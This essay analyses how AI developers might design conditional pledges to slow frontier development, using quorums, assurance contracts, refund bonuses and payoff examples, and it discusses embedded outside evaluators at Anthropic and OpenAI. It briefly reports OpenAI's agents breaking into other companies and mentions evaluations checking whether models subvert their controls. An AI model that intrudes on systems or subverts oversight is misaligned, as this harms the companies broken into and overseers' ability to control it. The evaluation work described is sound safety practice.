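Compute looks like the best of the three measures for setting a share, while capability is more useful for deciding which developers' compute to count in the total. Anthropic's share of the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI doubled during 2025, but its share of their combined compute rose only from about 35% to 41%. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so the compute shares will soon change too.

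The drafters of the Montreal and Kyoto protocols used shares from a past year, 1986 for Montreal and 1990 for Kyoto, so that no country could change its weight by what it did afterward. AI developers could likewise use a date before negotiations began, which would stop anyone from gaining a veto by buying more compute. Their figures would go out of date much faster than the emissions figures did, and a pledge still unsigned after a year would need new ones. The pledge could also set a threshold that leaves room for error in the estimates. If the threshold were 60% of the five developers' compute, Google DeepMind would have no veto even at the top of its estimated range, with the others at their central values, because the other four would still have 64%.

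## The case for acting without a threshold, or in steps as others join

If a pledge takes effect only once developers with two-thirds of compute have signed, and those with 65% have done so, all of them may keep racing as before. The Kyoto Protocol took seven years to meet its threshold, while Amodei fears for the internet in the next 6 to 12 months. Some people therefore want each developer to act now, whatever its rivals do. Others accept that a developer's restraint should depend on what its rivals do, but want that restraint to grow as more developers join instead of starting all at once.

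### Amodei's three steps

Amodei set out a plan in September that sorts measures by how much cooperation they need:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This takes industry-wide coordination, and some forms of it are legally difficult without government support.
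3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps need not come strictly in order. Amodei considers the first step the key to verifying any promise to slow down, so a company that takes it alone also prepares for a mutual pledge. If evaluators already worked inside developers A and B, each could later get evidence that the other had slowed down.

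Amodei also expects a good example to spread, an effect he calls the "race to the top". In his November essay, he describes how this works in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect, and rivals can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

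In the five-developer example, a developer that holds back alone ends at −2. If holding back also attracted staff and customers worth more than 2, the developer would gain by acting alone, and its rivals would have the same reason to follow. Such a gain is plausible for a published safety technique or an outside audit, but much less plausible for a long delay, which gives customers a reason to leave.

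Amodei acknowledges that a company has more influence on others when it leads, but that its lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one toward better practices and one toward superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he sees this as a bad trade. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still set an example from second place.

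### Whether OpenAI followed

Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI on the day Amodei's first essay appeared. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive such access. On 16 November, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

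Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

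In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the program falls short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the program as fulfilling the White House Accord, whose terms are less demanding, and did not mention the earlier pledge.

OpenAI followed Anthropic within ten weeks, with no threshold in place, but it adopted a weaker version. Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause, because OpenAI was already under pressure after its agents broke into other companies in July, and the Accord had committed it to an outside evaluator. A written mutual pledge would at least have defined "employee-like" before either company said what it would do.

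In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that the practice is worth copying in its voluntary form. He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they become inconvenient. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them to end up applying for jobs at the company. He instead compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

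That objection is a reason not to rely permanently on companies to volunteer, but it is a weaker reason against one company going first, since Amodei also asks governments to make the practice compulsory.

### What Anthropic gave up in November

Evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves. The measures that accompanied Amodei's second essay come closer to restraint, and Parekh lists the main ones:

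- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable.
- It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens who had already moved.
- Its pause in general releases will last until its filters against misuse improve.

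Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. He points out that six weeks is a long time when the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

The first measure, a waiting period, lets us compare what Anthropic will do alone with what it wants everyone to do. Amodei proposes a waiting period required by law of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of both in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). His figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

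| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimates the effect of the six-week postponement at only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. He still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly as practice for a longer one.

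Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is far harsher. He assumes six more generations of models will appear before people lose control of AI, so waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days. His main objection is that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees from rivals.

A small change to the five-developer example explains why a company might stop at 14 days. Suppose a developer loses little from its first bit of restraint and more from each further bit, so that it loses 3*r*² instead of 3*r* when it holds back by a fraction *r*. Its restraint is still worth *r* to each of the five. Acting alone, A gains *r* − 3*r*², which is highest when *r* is one-sixth. If all five hold back by one-sixth, each gets 0.75. If they agreed to hold back by five-sixths, each would get about 2.08.

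On these numbers, unilateral steps are worthwhile and capture over a third of the possible gain. But a company acting alone stops once going further would be against its own interest, and A would choose one-sixth whatever its rivals did. A modest step taken alone is therefore weak evidence that a company would take a large one with others.

### Stopping alone

Some critics want a company to act even if doing so seriously harms it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and tell others to stop, unless they have a very good reason not to. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness".

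The writer Scott Alexander thinks a careful company that stops today gives up a lead it would need for a later joint pause. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) would prefer a global pause, but if nobody can arrange one, he wants the leading companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the rest lasts. They would spend that time on alignment research with models close to superintelligence. In June, Anthropic repeated its own argument against slowing down alone (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026).

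Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that the fallback in practice means racing ahead because "we are the good guys". He prefers rules that would improve the world if everybody followed them, and any developer convinced of its own virtue could follow the fallback.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving defends a more limited stop, in which one company halts its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if its pause does not lead others to pause. If A tries this for a tenth of the period, it loses 0.2, a tenth of the 2 it would lose by holding back alone throughout. If the other four then join for the remaining nine-tenths, A gains 1.8. The trial is worthwhile if the chance of bringing everyone in is better than one in nine and A's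 customers would come back if it had to resume.

Irving also disputes the assumption that a conditional pledge is easier to get than a pause. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams, but one that makes a conditional promise must commit to act later on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. Anthropic's clauses about its competitors support his point, since they leave "strong evidence" undefined. A pledge triggered by signatures avoids part of this problem.

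### Letting each developer name its own condition

Under a quorum, the drafters choose one number for everyone. *The binary conditional contribution mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) describes a mechanism that lets each participant choose their own. Each one pledges, "I will contribute if at least *k* of us contribute in total." The mechanism then finds the largest group in which every member's condition holds, and only that group contributes.

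Suppose E's cost is 6 and the others' is 3. E would lose even if all five held back, so it doesn't offer to join. A to D each gain once four hold back, so each names four as its minimum, and the pledge starts with those four. Nobody has to guess how many developers are reluctant, as the drafters of a quorum would.

The rule does not guarantee a good result in a single round, because if all five refuse, no developer can change the outcome by itself. The main theoretical result assumes that participants revise their offers repeatedly, make only changes that leave them no worse off, and never make an offer that could leave them worse off than if nobody contributed. Their offers can then settle only on a Pareto efficient outcome, where nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

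With five willing developers, none loses anything by naming five. Once all have done so, the pledge starts and each gets 2. But A can then change its number to four with no immediate effect. If B, C and D do the same, E can withdraw its offer and get 4, while the others keep holding back and get 1 each. That outcome is Pareto efficient too, because E would lose 2 by rejoining. The mechanism gets the developers away from zero, but it doesn't remove Barrett's free rider.

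*The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) extends the rule to contributions of any size. A participant can offer a small amount if the total reaches one level and a larger amount if it reaches another. In laboratory experiments with both versions, people contributed more than when each decided how much to give without conditions. The subjects played many rounds for small sums and could not break an offer once made. AI developers would have few rounds in which to learn, and they could lose their place in the market after a bad one.

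### A schedule for the five developers

Offers of different sizes allow a graduated pledge, in which every signer holds back a little when few have joined and more as others join. The table compares two schedules for the original example, in which full restraint has a cost of 3. A developer that holds back by 40% bears 40% of the cost and provides 40% of the benefit.

| Signers | Even steps: restraint | Signer gets | Outsider gets | Steep steps: restraint | Signer gets | Outsider gets |
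|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 0 | 1.8 | 10% | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.8 | 3.2 | 40% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | – | 100% | 2 | – |

Nobody signs under the even schedule, although it looks fairer. When four have signed, the fifth gets 3.2 by staying out and 2 by joining. Staying out is also better at every earlier stage.

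The steep schedule works because each late signature sharply increases how much the other signers hold back. The fifth developer gets 2 by joining and 1.6 by staying out, and the fourth gets 0.4 by joining and 0.3 by staying out, so both join. The fifth joins only if four signers would hold back by less than 50%, because an outsider gets four times their level of restraint, which must be less than the 2 it gets by joining.

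If all five are willing, the steep schedule and unanimity both produce the full gain of 10, and a quorum of four produces 8. If E's cost is 6 and it refuses, unanimity produces nothing, the quorum produces 8 and the steep schedule produces 3.2. The schedule therefore suits drafters who can't tell whether the last developer is reluctant or just hoping to free-ride.

Under the schedule, E's refusal leaves each of the others 1.6 worse off, compared with 2 under unanimity, so E still has most of a holdout's power. The schedule also has the same credibility problem as a unanimity rule, since four signers who had given up on E joining would do better to hold back fully and get 1 each instead of 0.4.

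### Writing the schedule down

In practice, a schedule needs a form of restraint that can be increased by degrees. Amodei's waiting period is a good candidate because it is measured in days. With a maximum of 90 days, the steep schedule would require no wait for one or two signers, 9 days for three, 36 for four and 90 for five. Lifland's estimates suggest that the benefit would grow roughly in line with the wait. Staff transfers or "more caution" would be much harder to divide into steps.

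Even a wait measured in days is hard to observe from outside. Somebody must know when a developer finished training a model, whether the model was a significant advance, and whether any team used it for capability research during the wait. A schedule also requires settling who has joined at every step, rather than just once as with a single threshold. If one developer left, the others' wait could fall from 90 days to 36 while a new model was partway through it, so the pledge would need a rule for which wait applied.

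The early steps may also be too small to justify their fixed costs. Suppose that admitting inspectors and keeping records costs each signer 0.5, however long the wait. With four signers holding back by 40%, each would then end at −0.1, worse than with no pledge. Competition can create a similar problem even without that fixed cost. Suppose E would take business worth 2 from each of the four signers if they held back fully, and 40% of that if they held back by 40%. At 40%, each would lose 0.8 to E and end at −0.4, which is a smaller loss than under full restraint but still a loss.

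## What assurance contracts show about pledges that bind only above a threshold

Every rule discussed so far assumes that developers will sign if a threshold protects them from acting alone, and that those that sign will then hold back. AI companies have never tried this with a mutual slowdown, but economists have studied similar promises for decades, mostly among people raising money for something they all want.

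An assurance contract is a pledge to contribute that binds only if enough others pledge too. An organizer might announce a $300 target for a streetlight and a deadline at the end of the month, and neighbors pledge whatever they like. If the pledges reach $300 in time, the organizer puts up the light. Otherwise everyone gets a full refund. A developers' pledge with an activation condition works the same way, except that developers contribute restraint instead of money.

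The economist Alexander Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains the effect of a threshold with a town that needs a dike to hold back a flood. A resident who works on the dike while everyone else stays home wastes effort worth 100. If the others build it, the resident gets 900 by helping and 950 by staying home. Suppose the mayor announces that work will begin only if enough people turn up. Nobody then risks losing 100, but a resident still gets 50 more by staying home if the others build the dike. To remove that incentive too, the mayor must announce that work will begin only if everyone turns up. The two announcements correspond to a quorum and a unanimity rule, respectively.

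### Why nobody may sign

Even the stricter announcement doesn't guarantee a dike. Under a unanimity rule, the five developers can sign or refuse in 32 combinations. Of these, 27 are equilibria, meaning that no developer could do better by changing only its own decision, but the pledge takes effect in only one of them. If A, B and C have signed, for example, neither D nor E can bring the pledge into effect alone, and nobody gains by withdrawing. The other five combinations, those with exactly four signatures, are not equilibria because the missing developer would gain 2 by signing.

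If signing also lowers a developer's payoff slightly, such as by the 0.1 for lawyers and awkward questions, the only two equilibria left are that everyone signs or nobody does. Tabarrok points out that pessimism is then self-fulfilling. If A expects B to refuse, A refuses, which gives B a reason to refuse too.

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989) reached a more hopeful result in *Provision of Public Goods*. In their model, people pledge any amount toward a streetlight and get a refund if the total falls short. They proved that, under certain conditions, the group pays for the light whenever its total value to them exceeds its cost.

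Suppose the light costs 1 and each of two neighbors values it at 0.6. Pledges of 0.5 each would be an equilibrium, but so would pledges of zero, since neither neighbor would pay the full cost alone. Bagnoli and Lipman rule out the second outcome with two assumptions. The first is that nobody pledges more than the light is worth to them, so each neighbor can expect at most 0.6 from the other. A pledge below 0.4 could therefore never get the light built, while a larger one might. The second is that each person's choice must remain sensible if others occasionally make mistakes. Together, these assumptions eliminate every equilibrium in which a worthwhile light goes unbuilt.

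Similar reasoning favors a complete pledge among the five developers, but it fails if signing carries even a small burden. Bagnoli and Lipman also assume that everyone knows how much everyone else values the light. They warn that people may pledge too little without this knowledge, because they weigh a smaller payment against a greater risk of failure. Rival AI companies are closer to that case because they guard their costs and plans.

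Bagnoli and Lipman's simplest result also covers only a single streetlight. Suppose instead that two neighbors each value a first light at 1 and a second at 0.7, and that one light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. They would be better off with both lights, but one of them would have to pledge at least half the cost, or 1.15. That neighbor could save 1 by pledging less and would lose only the second light, worth 0.7. Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by collecting pledges in rounds, one light at a time. Developers could do the same with a waiting period after training a model. They could first collect signatures for a two-week wait, then hold a new round for a longer one, with a separate threshold for each.

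### Paying those who sign if the pledge fails

Tabarrok's solution to self-fulfilling pessimism is to pay people if the contract they signed fails. An entrepreneur offers everyone the same terms. If enough people accept, each of them pays a set price and the entrepreneur provides the good. If too few accept, the entrepreneur pays a bonus to each person who did. Tabarrok named this a *dominant* assurance contract because, under the right terms, accepting is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the others do.

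The table shows A's payoff in the original example when a sponsor, perhaps a foundation or a government, promises to pay each signatory 0.5 if the pledge fails.

| Others who have signed | Unanimity: A signs | Unanimity: A refuses | Quorum of four: A signs | Quorum of four: A refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Under unanimity, A should sign in every row, so it no longer needs to guess what its rivals will do. All five sign, and the sponsor pays nothing. Tabarrok compares this to deposit insurance, which can prevent a bank run because depositors know they would get their money back. The bonus can be small, as long as it exceeds the cost of signing.

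Under a quorum of four, the bonus still prevents the outcome in which nobody signs, since a lone signer would get 0.5. But it doesn't remove the reward for staying out, so A still does better not to sign if the other four do. Tabarrok finds more generally that if the contract needs fewer than all the participants, exactly the required number accept and the rest free-ride.

The bonus can still help a quorum succeed. Suppose the five developers can't settle who stays out, and each signs with the same probability, set where signing and refusing are equally attractive. Without a bonus, that probability is 67%, and the pledge takes effect 46% of the time. With a bonus of 0.5, it is 73%, and the pledge takes effect 59% of the time. Doubling the bonus to 1 raises the pledge's chance of taking effect only to 65%.

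The sponsor's risk is greatest when a developer really doesn't want the pledge. If restraint costs E 6 and the rule is unanimity, A to D all sign, E refuses, and the sponsor pays out 2 for a pledge that never takes effect. Tabarrok also considered the case where people's valuations are private. If those valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and a profit-seeking entrepreneur sets the terms for a large group, the contract succeeds only about half the time. A sponsor that didn't need to make a profit could offer better terms, but it would be just as uncertain about who would sign.

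Bonuses can also be too large. Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, studied bonuses proportional to each pledge. In their model, the group always provides the good if the total bonus pool does not exceed the good's net value. For the five developers, that value is 10. If the sponsor offered each signer 3 and E refused to sign, A to D would get 12 between them. They could secretly pay E more than the 2 it would have gained from the pledge, and all five would be better off than if they had slowed down.

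A developer could fund the bonus itself. In another paper, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas argue that entrepreneurs with strong projects are more willing to offer bonuses because they are less likely to have to pay them, so investors can treat the offer as a sign of quality. If A promised 0.5 to each rival that signed a failed pledge, and then refused to sign after the other four had signed, it would owe them 2 in total. That risk would make A's offer to slow down more believable than a speech would. But the rivals would need to trust A to pay. Tabarrok assumes that the contract is enforceable, which is easier to arrange for a cash payment than for a promise to slow down research.

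### How often groups reach the target

Real groups miss the target far more often than Bagnoli and Lipman's result suggests. *Predicting Efficiency in Threshold Public Good Games* (Alberti, Cartwright and Cartwright, 2021) reports that groups usually succeed between 30% and 70% of the time in experiments where people choose how much to give. Players don't settle into an equilibrium with practice, either. A group that gives exactly the required total in one round usually gives a different total in later rounds.

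The usual refund seems to help only in some circumstances. Cartwright and Stepanova (2015), in *The consequences of a refund in threshold public good games*, found that refunds made groups more efficient only when players had little money relative to the target. Alberti and colleagues conclude that groups fail mainly because they can't coordinate on who gives how much, and less because they fear wasting their contributions. A pledge that demands the same restraint from every signer avoids some of that coordination problem. However, Cadsby and Maynes (1999), in *Voluntary provision of threshold public goods with continuous contributions*, found that people gave more, and reached the target more easily, when they could choose any amount than when they had to give all or nothing. Their players also gave more with a money-back guarantee.

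In a test on real donors, refunds increased the size of gifts but not the number of givers. List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, wrote to 3,000 households in Florida to raise money for computers at a new university research center. They divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a $3,000 computer. They told each group that the center already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the price, and promised half the groups a refund if the group missed its target. The refund raised total gifts by 21%, from $2,492 to $3,017, but 91 households gave with a refund and 92 without. The number of givers is the more relevant result for a developer that must either sign or refuse.

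The money already raised had a much larger effect. As it rose from 10% to 67% of the price, the number of givers rose from 37 to 82 and total gifts from $581 to $3,260. A pledge might likewise attract more signatures if a large developer had already committed. But the donors gave an average of $30, and few could have expected their own gift to decide the outcome, whereas a company might see its rival's early commitment as a chance to free-ride.

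### Testing the bonus

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) has the clearest comparison of contracts with and without a bonus. The experiment involved 280 students at Purdue University, in groups of ten. Each group had two minutes per round to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. Each student's private value for the project was a random amount between 20 and 100, so an average project was worth 600 to the group, twice its cost. Students could see the running total and pledge as often as they liked, but couldn't withdraw a pledge.

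Some projects offered only a refund. Others added a bonus of 20% of each pledge if the project failed, either for all pledges or just for those made in the first minute.

| Result | Refund only | Bonus for any pledge | Bonus for early pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 154 of 230 (67.0%) |
| Average shortfall of failed projects | 86 | 29 | 50 |
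| Projects that one more person could complete at some point | 65% | 94% | 89% |
| Share of those projects that succeeded | 67% | 65% | 75% |

Both bonuses clearly raised the success rate, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The last two rows suggest why the bonuses worked. With a bonus, far more projects got close enough for one person to complete them, but once a project had got that close, the bonus for any pledge made almost no difference to whether somebody did. This fits the theory that a bonus reduces people's fear that a project will fail but not their wish to let someone else pay for it.

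The success rate also fell as students gained experience, because they increasingly waited until the final seconds to see what others would give. Developers might avoid this decline because they would make the decision only once or a few times, but a pledge with a public deadline could encourage the same waiting. One remedy is to offer a bonus only for early signatures. Among the students, a bonus for early pledges produced more pledges in the first minute, and giving continued after the bonus expired.

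The students had far less money at stake than a developer would. At 50 experimental dollars to one real dollar, a whole project cost $6. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion, about OpenAI's recent level, would lose $500 million if its sales fell by 1%. The projects were also better value than the developers' pledge. In the five-developer example, a complete pledge produces benefits of 25 at a cost of 15, a ratio of 1.7, while the students' projects averaged 2. Cason and colleagues found that groups were more likely to fund more valuable projects.

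Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a newer experiment with a rule closer to a quorum. Several owners must agree to sell before a project can go ahead, but owners who hold out can earn more than those who sell. By the second half of the sessions, a bonus for owners who had agreed to sell when a sale failed increased the number of sales by 35% and made groups reach the threshold nearly twice as often. A bonus may therefore be worth offering even if the rule leaves room for free riders. Sponsors have little experience with it outside the laboratory, though, and *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)*, a forum post recommending the idea, described it as unused.

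### The order of signing

In *Simultaneous versus sequential public good provision and the role of refunds*, Gronberg, Coats and Grosskopf (2009) also found that, for any given refund rule, groups were more efficient when people contributed one after another than when everyone contributed at once.

For the five developers, the benefit depends on the activation condition. Suppose the pledge takes effect only if all five sign, and they decide in order from A to E, each seeing the earlier signatures. Once the other four have signed, E gets 2 by signing and 0 by refusing, so it signs. D can foresee this and signs too, and the same reasoning applies to C, B and A. This removes the fear that nobody will sign, and no sponsor has to offer a bonus. It works only if all five would gain from the pledge and know it.

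Going first is harmless under unanimity, but if A goes first under a quorum of four, it has a reason to refuse. The other four must then all sign for the pledge to take effect, and each gets 1 while A gets 4. Kohnz also found simultaneous signing better in a model of treaties. An open register of signatures therefore suits a unanimity rule better than a quorum.

### Pledges that fall short or seem unfair

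An ordinary assurance contract achieves nothing if it misses its target, whereas each developer's restraint makes the world somewhat safer even if few others join. Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, tested a game with that feature, in which every contribution brought some benefit and reaching a threshold brought more. Almost all groups reached the threshold. An automatic refund increased contributions only slightly more than no refund, and an optional refund that players chose afterward did relatively poorly. If the same holds for AI, the drafters should settle in advance what happens to signers if the pledge fails.

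People may object to a threshold even when it makes economic sense. In a 2009 experiment, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl let groups of four decide whether to set up an institution that would make its members contribute fully to a common project. Players first said whether they would join, and those willing then had to agree unanimously to set it up. In theory, a smaller institution could benefit its members even if someone free-rode by staying out. But players often voted down such institutions, and most of the institutions they set up included all four players.

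That result complicates Barrett's argument that A to D would go ahead without E if E refused a unanimous pledge. Players in the experiment often gave up the gain from forming a smaller group when an outsider would get more. If AI executives behaved similarly, a unanimity rule would be more credible than Barrett's model suggests, and a quorum rule would be less likely to attract enough signers. Executives who answer to shareholders might care less about fairness, but they would have a commercial reason to object to an outsider that could overtake them.

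A developer that refuses a pledge may be objecting to poor terms. Winn and McCarter found in *Who's Holding Out* that when a buyer needs several adjoining plots of land, low offers from the buyer cause much of the loss that observers might blame on stubborn sellers. Giving the buyer a less valuable substitute plot cut delays by 36% and almost eliminated failed purchases. Having another acceptable combination of signers can similarly make agreement on a pledge easier.

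### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Thresholds work well only if people know where they are. Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this in 2012 with groups of ten players who had to contribute enough to prevent a catastrophe that would cost every player money. When players knew that they needed 150 units, most groups avoided the catastrophe. When they knew only that the number lay between 100 and 200, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made little difference. In a 2014 follow-up that varied the range of possible thresholds, players often cooperated when the range was narrower than a certain width, and almost always failed when it was wider.

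In the five-developer example, suppose the other four have signed and A doesn't know whether the pledge needs four signatures or five. Refusing gives A 4 if four are enough and 0 if five are needed. Signing gives A 2 either way. A should therefore refuse if it thinks the chance that four are enough is above one-half.

The catastrophe in these experiments had a natural threshold, like a tipping point in the climate. AI developers can't be sure how much restraint would prevent a disaster, and no clause in a pledge can remove that uncertainty. But they can choose an activation condition that everyone can verify. If all five companies must sign before the pledge takes effect, A knows that its signature matters. A would be much less sure under a threshold of two-thirds of compute, unless the drafters fix each developer's share before inviting anyone to sign.

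### Hiding names until enough have signed

Some people hesitate to sign a pledge because others might punish them for it, even if the pledge doesn't yet require anything. One solution is an open letter whose signatures stay hidden until enough people have signed. For example, university staff might criticize their administration in a letter and publish their names only after a hundred of them had signed.

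*SeCritMass* (Breuer 2024) describes an encrypted assurance contract. People sign a petition in encrypted form, using the established ElGamal method, and the system decrypts the signatures only if the petition has gathered a set number. Breuer suggests using it to report misconduct when complainants are reluctant to come forward alone. The proposed walkout by AI researchers has the same need for secrecy.

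Companies have less to fear from signing early, though a listed company might not want investors to learn that it had offered to slow down if nothing came of it. Secrecy could also discourage others from signing. In the charity experiment, a large sum already raised attracted more donors, and developers can't respond to a rival's commitment if they don't know about it. Publishing the number of signatures without the names would preserve some of that effect. But if four of five developers had signed, the fifth would know it was the only one left, while the public wouldn't know which company to press. Anonymity is easier to justify for an employee who could lose a visa than for a company that says it would slow down if the others did.

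### Keeping the promise afterward

Reaching a threshold doesn't ensure that people do what they promised. The Free State Project, which the political scientist Jason Sorens started in 2001, asked supporters of limited government to pledge to move to the same American state within five years of the 20,000th signature. The signers chose New Hampshire in 2003, and the project announced in February 2016 that it had reached its target. About 2,000 people had moved by then. By 2022, after the five years had passed, a little over 6,000 had moved, less than a third of the number who had pledged.

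The threshold helped the project recruit, and 6,000 people moving to a new state is a considerable achievement. But signing required almost nothing, the project held no deposit, and nobody could make the signers move. Many of their lives must also have changed during the 15 years it took to find 20,000 of them.

A developer would need much more reliable partners than the Free State signers. If all five developers have signed and A keeps its word, A can expect to break even only if each of the others has at least a 50% chance of keeping theirs. If that chance were about 30%, as it was for the Free State signers, A would expect to end at −0.8. With only four signers, each of the other three would need to be at least 67% reliable for A to break even. A smaller pledge is easier to start, but it can tolerate fewer broken promises.

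Having only a few signers does put more pressure on each one to comply. If one of 20,000 people who pledged to move to New Hampshire fails to go, nobody notices, but if OpenAI or Google broke a pledge among five companies, employees, customers and the press would have reason to care. The other signers could also resume racing. Both kinds of pressure require somebody to discover the breach, and they may come too late if the cheater already has a decisive lead.

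Crowdfunding avoids most of this problem because the organizer can collect the money as soon as the campaign succeeds. The students in Cason and colleagues' experiment couldn't pledge and then decide not to pay. A company that pledges to slow down has to keep its promise every day for months, and it can usually rewrite a policy it adopted by itself. The high success rates in the bonus experiments are therefore evidence about getting signatures, and give little reason to expect compliance.

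Developers could make their pledge more like crowdfunding by depositing money with a third party when they sign. If too few signed, those who had would get their deposits back. If the pledge took effect, a developer that broke it would lose its deposit. As with the fine in Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement, a deposit of slightly more than 2 would be enough in the example if every breach were discovered. If the chance of discovery were only one-half, each deposit would have to be larger than 4, which is more than the cost of the restraint.

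## How much power a single refusal gives

Suppose a pledge takes effect only if all five developers sign, and A to D have signed but E refuses. What E can gain depends on why it refuses and on what the other four do next.

| Why E refuses | E's position in the example | What could change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The pledge is bad for E | Its cost is 6, so a complete pledge leaves it at −1 | Compensate E, or go ahead without it |
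| E wants a concession | It would gain 2 by signing but hopes to get more | Convince E that waiting will bring it nothing |
| E expects the others to go ahead anyway | It gets 2 by signing and 4 if they hold back without it | Convince E that they won't, or make staying out less attractive |

If the others pay a developer that would have gained by signing anyway, the next developer has a reason to refuse too. If they don't pay a developer that would really lose by signing, everyone stays at 0. They often can't tell which situation they are in, because E can claim it would lose by signing whatever its real reason for refusing.

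### Why E may not believe a unanimity rule

Barrett's work on treaties implies that E may not believe the others would stick to a unanimity rule, because A to D could still gain by signing a new pledge without E. E would then get 4, compared with 2 for signing, so refusing has the higher expected payoff if E thinks the chance of a new pledge is above one-half.

The rule deters E only if A to D can bind themselves not to go ahead without E. An announcement is not enough, because once E has refused, each of them gives up 1 by keeping its word. E would believe them if each deposited slightly more than 1 with a third party, to be forfeited if it joined a smaller pledge within the year. But if E's cost really was 6, the deposits would also prevent the four-member pledge that was the best available outcome.

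The problem stops at four signers, because A, B and C would only break even without D and would have no reason to continue. This protection depends on what members do when they break even. Hong and Karp (2012), in *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment*, use the same payoffs but assume that they will act. A, B and C then carry on, D gets 3 by leaving, and the pledge shrinks to three members who gain nothing. If restraint cost slightly more than 3, three signers would lose by holding back and D would have to stay.

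### The right to stay away from the bargaining

According to the Coase theorem, people who can make and enforce agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. If their first agreement leaves some gain unused, they can negotiate a better one and share the extra gain. By this reasoning, five developers that could gain 10 together should not settle for 8 or 0.

In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997; journal version 2000), Dixit and Olson replied that a truly voluntary agreement has two stages. Each party first decides alone whether to take part, and those who do then bargain. Only the second stage works as Coase expected. In a simple model of a public good, they found outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs upset the efficient outcome. They concluded by outlining a kind of coercion that would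 restore efficiency.

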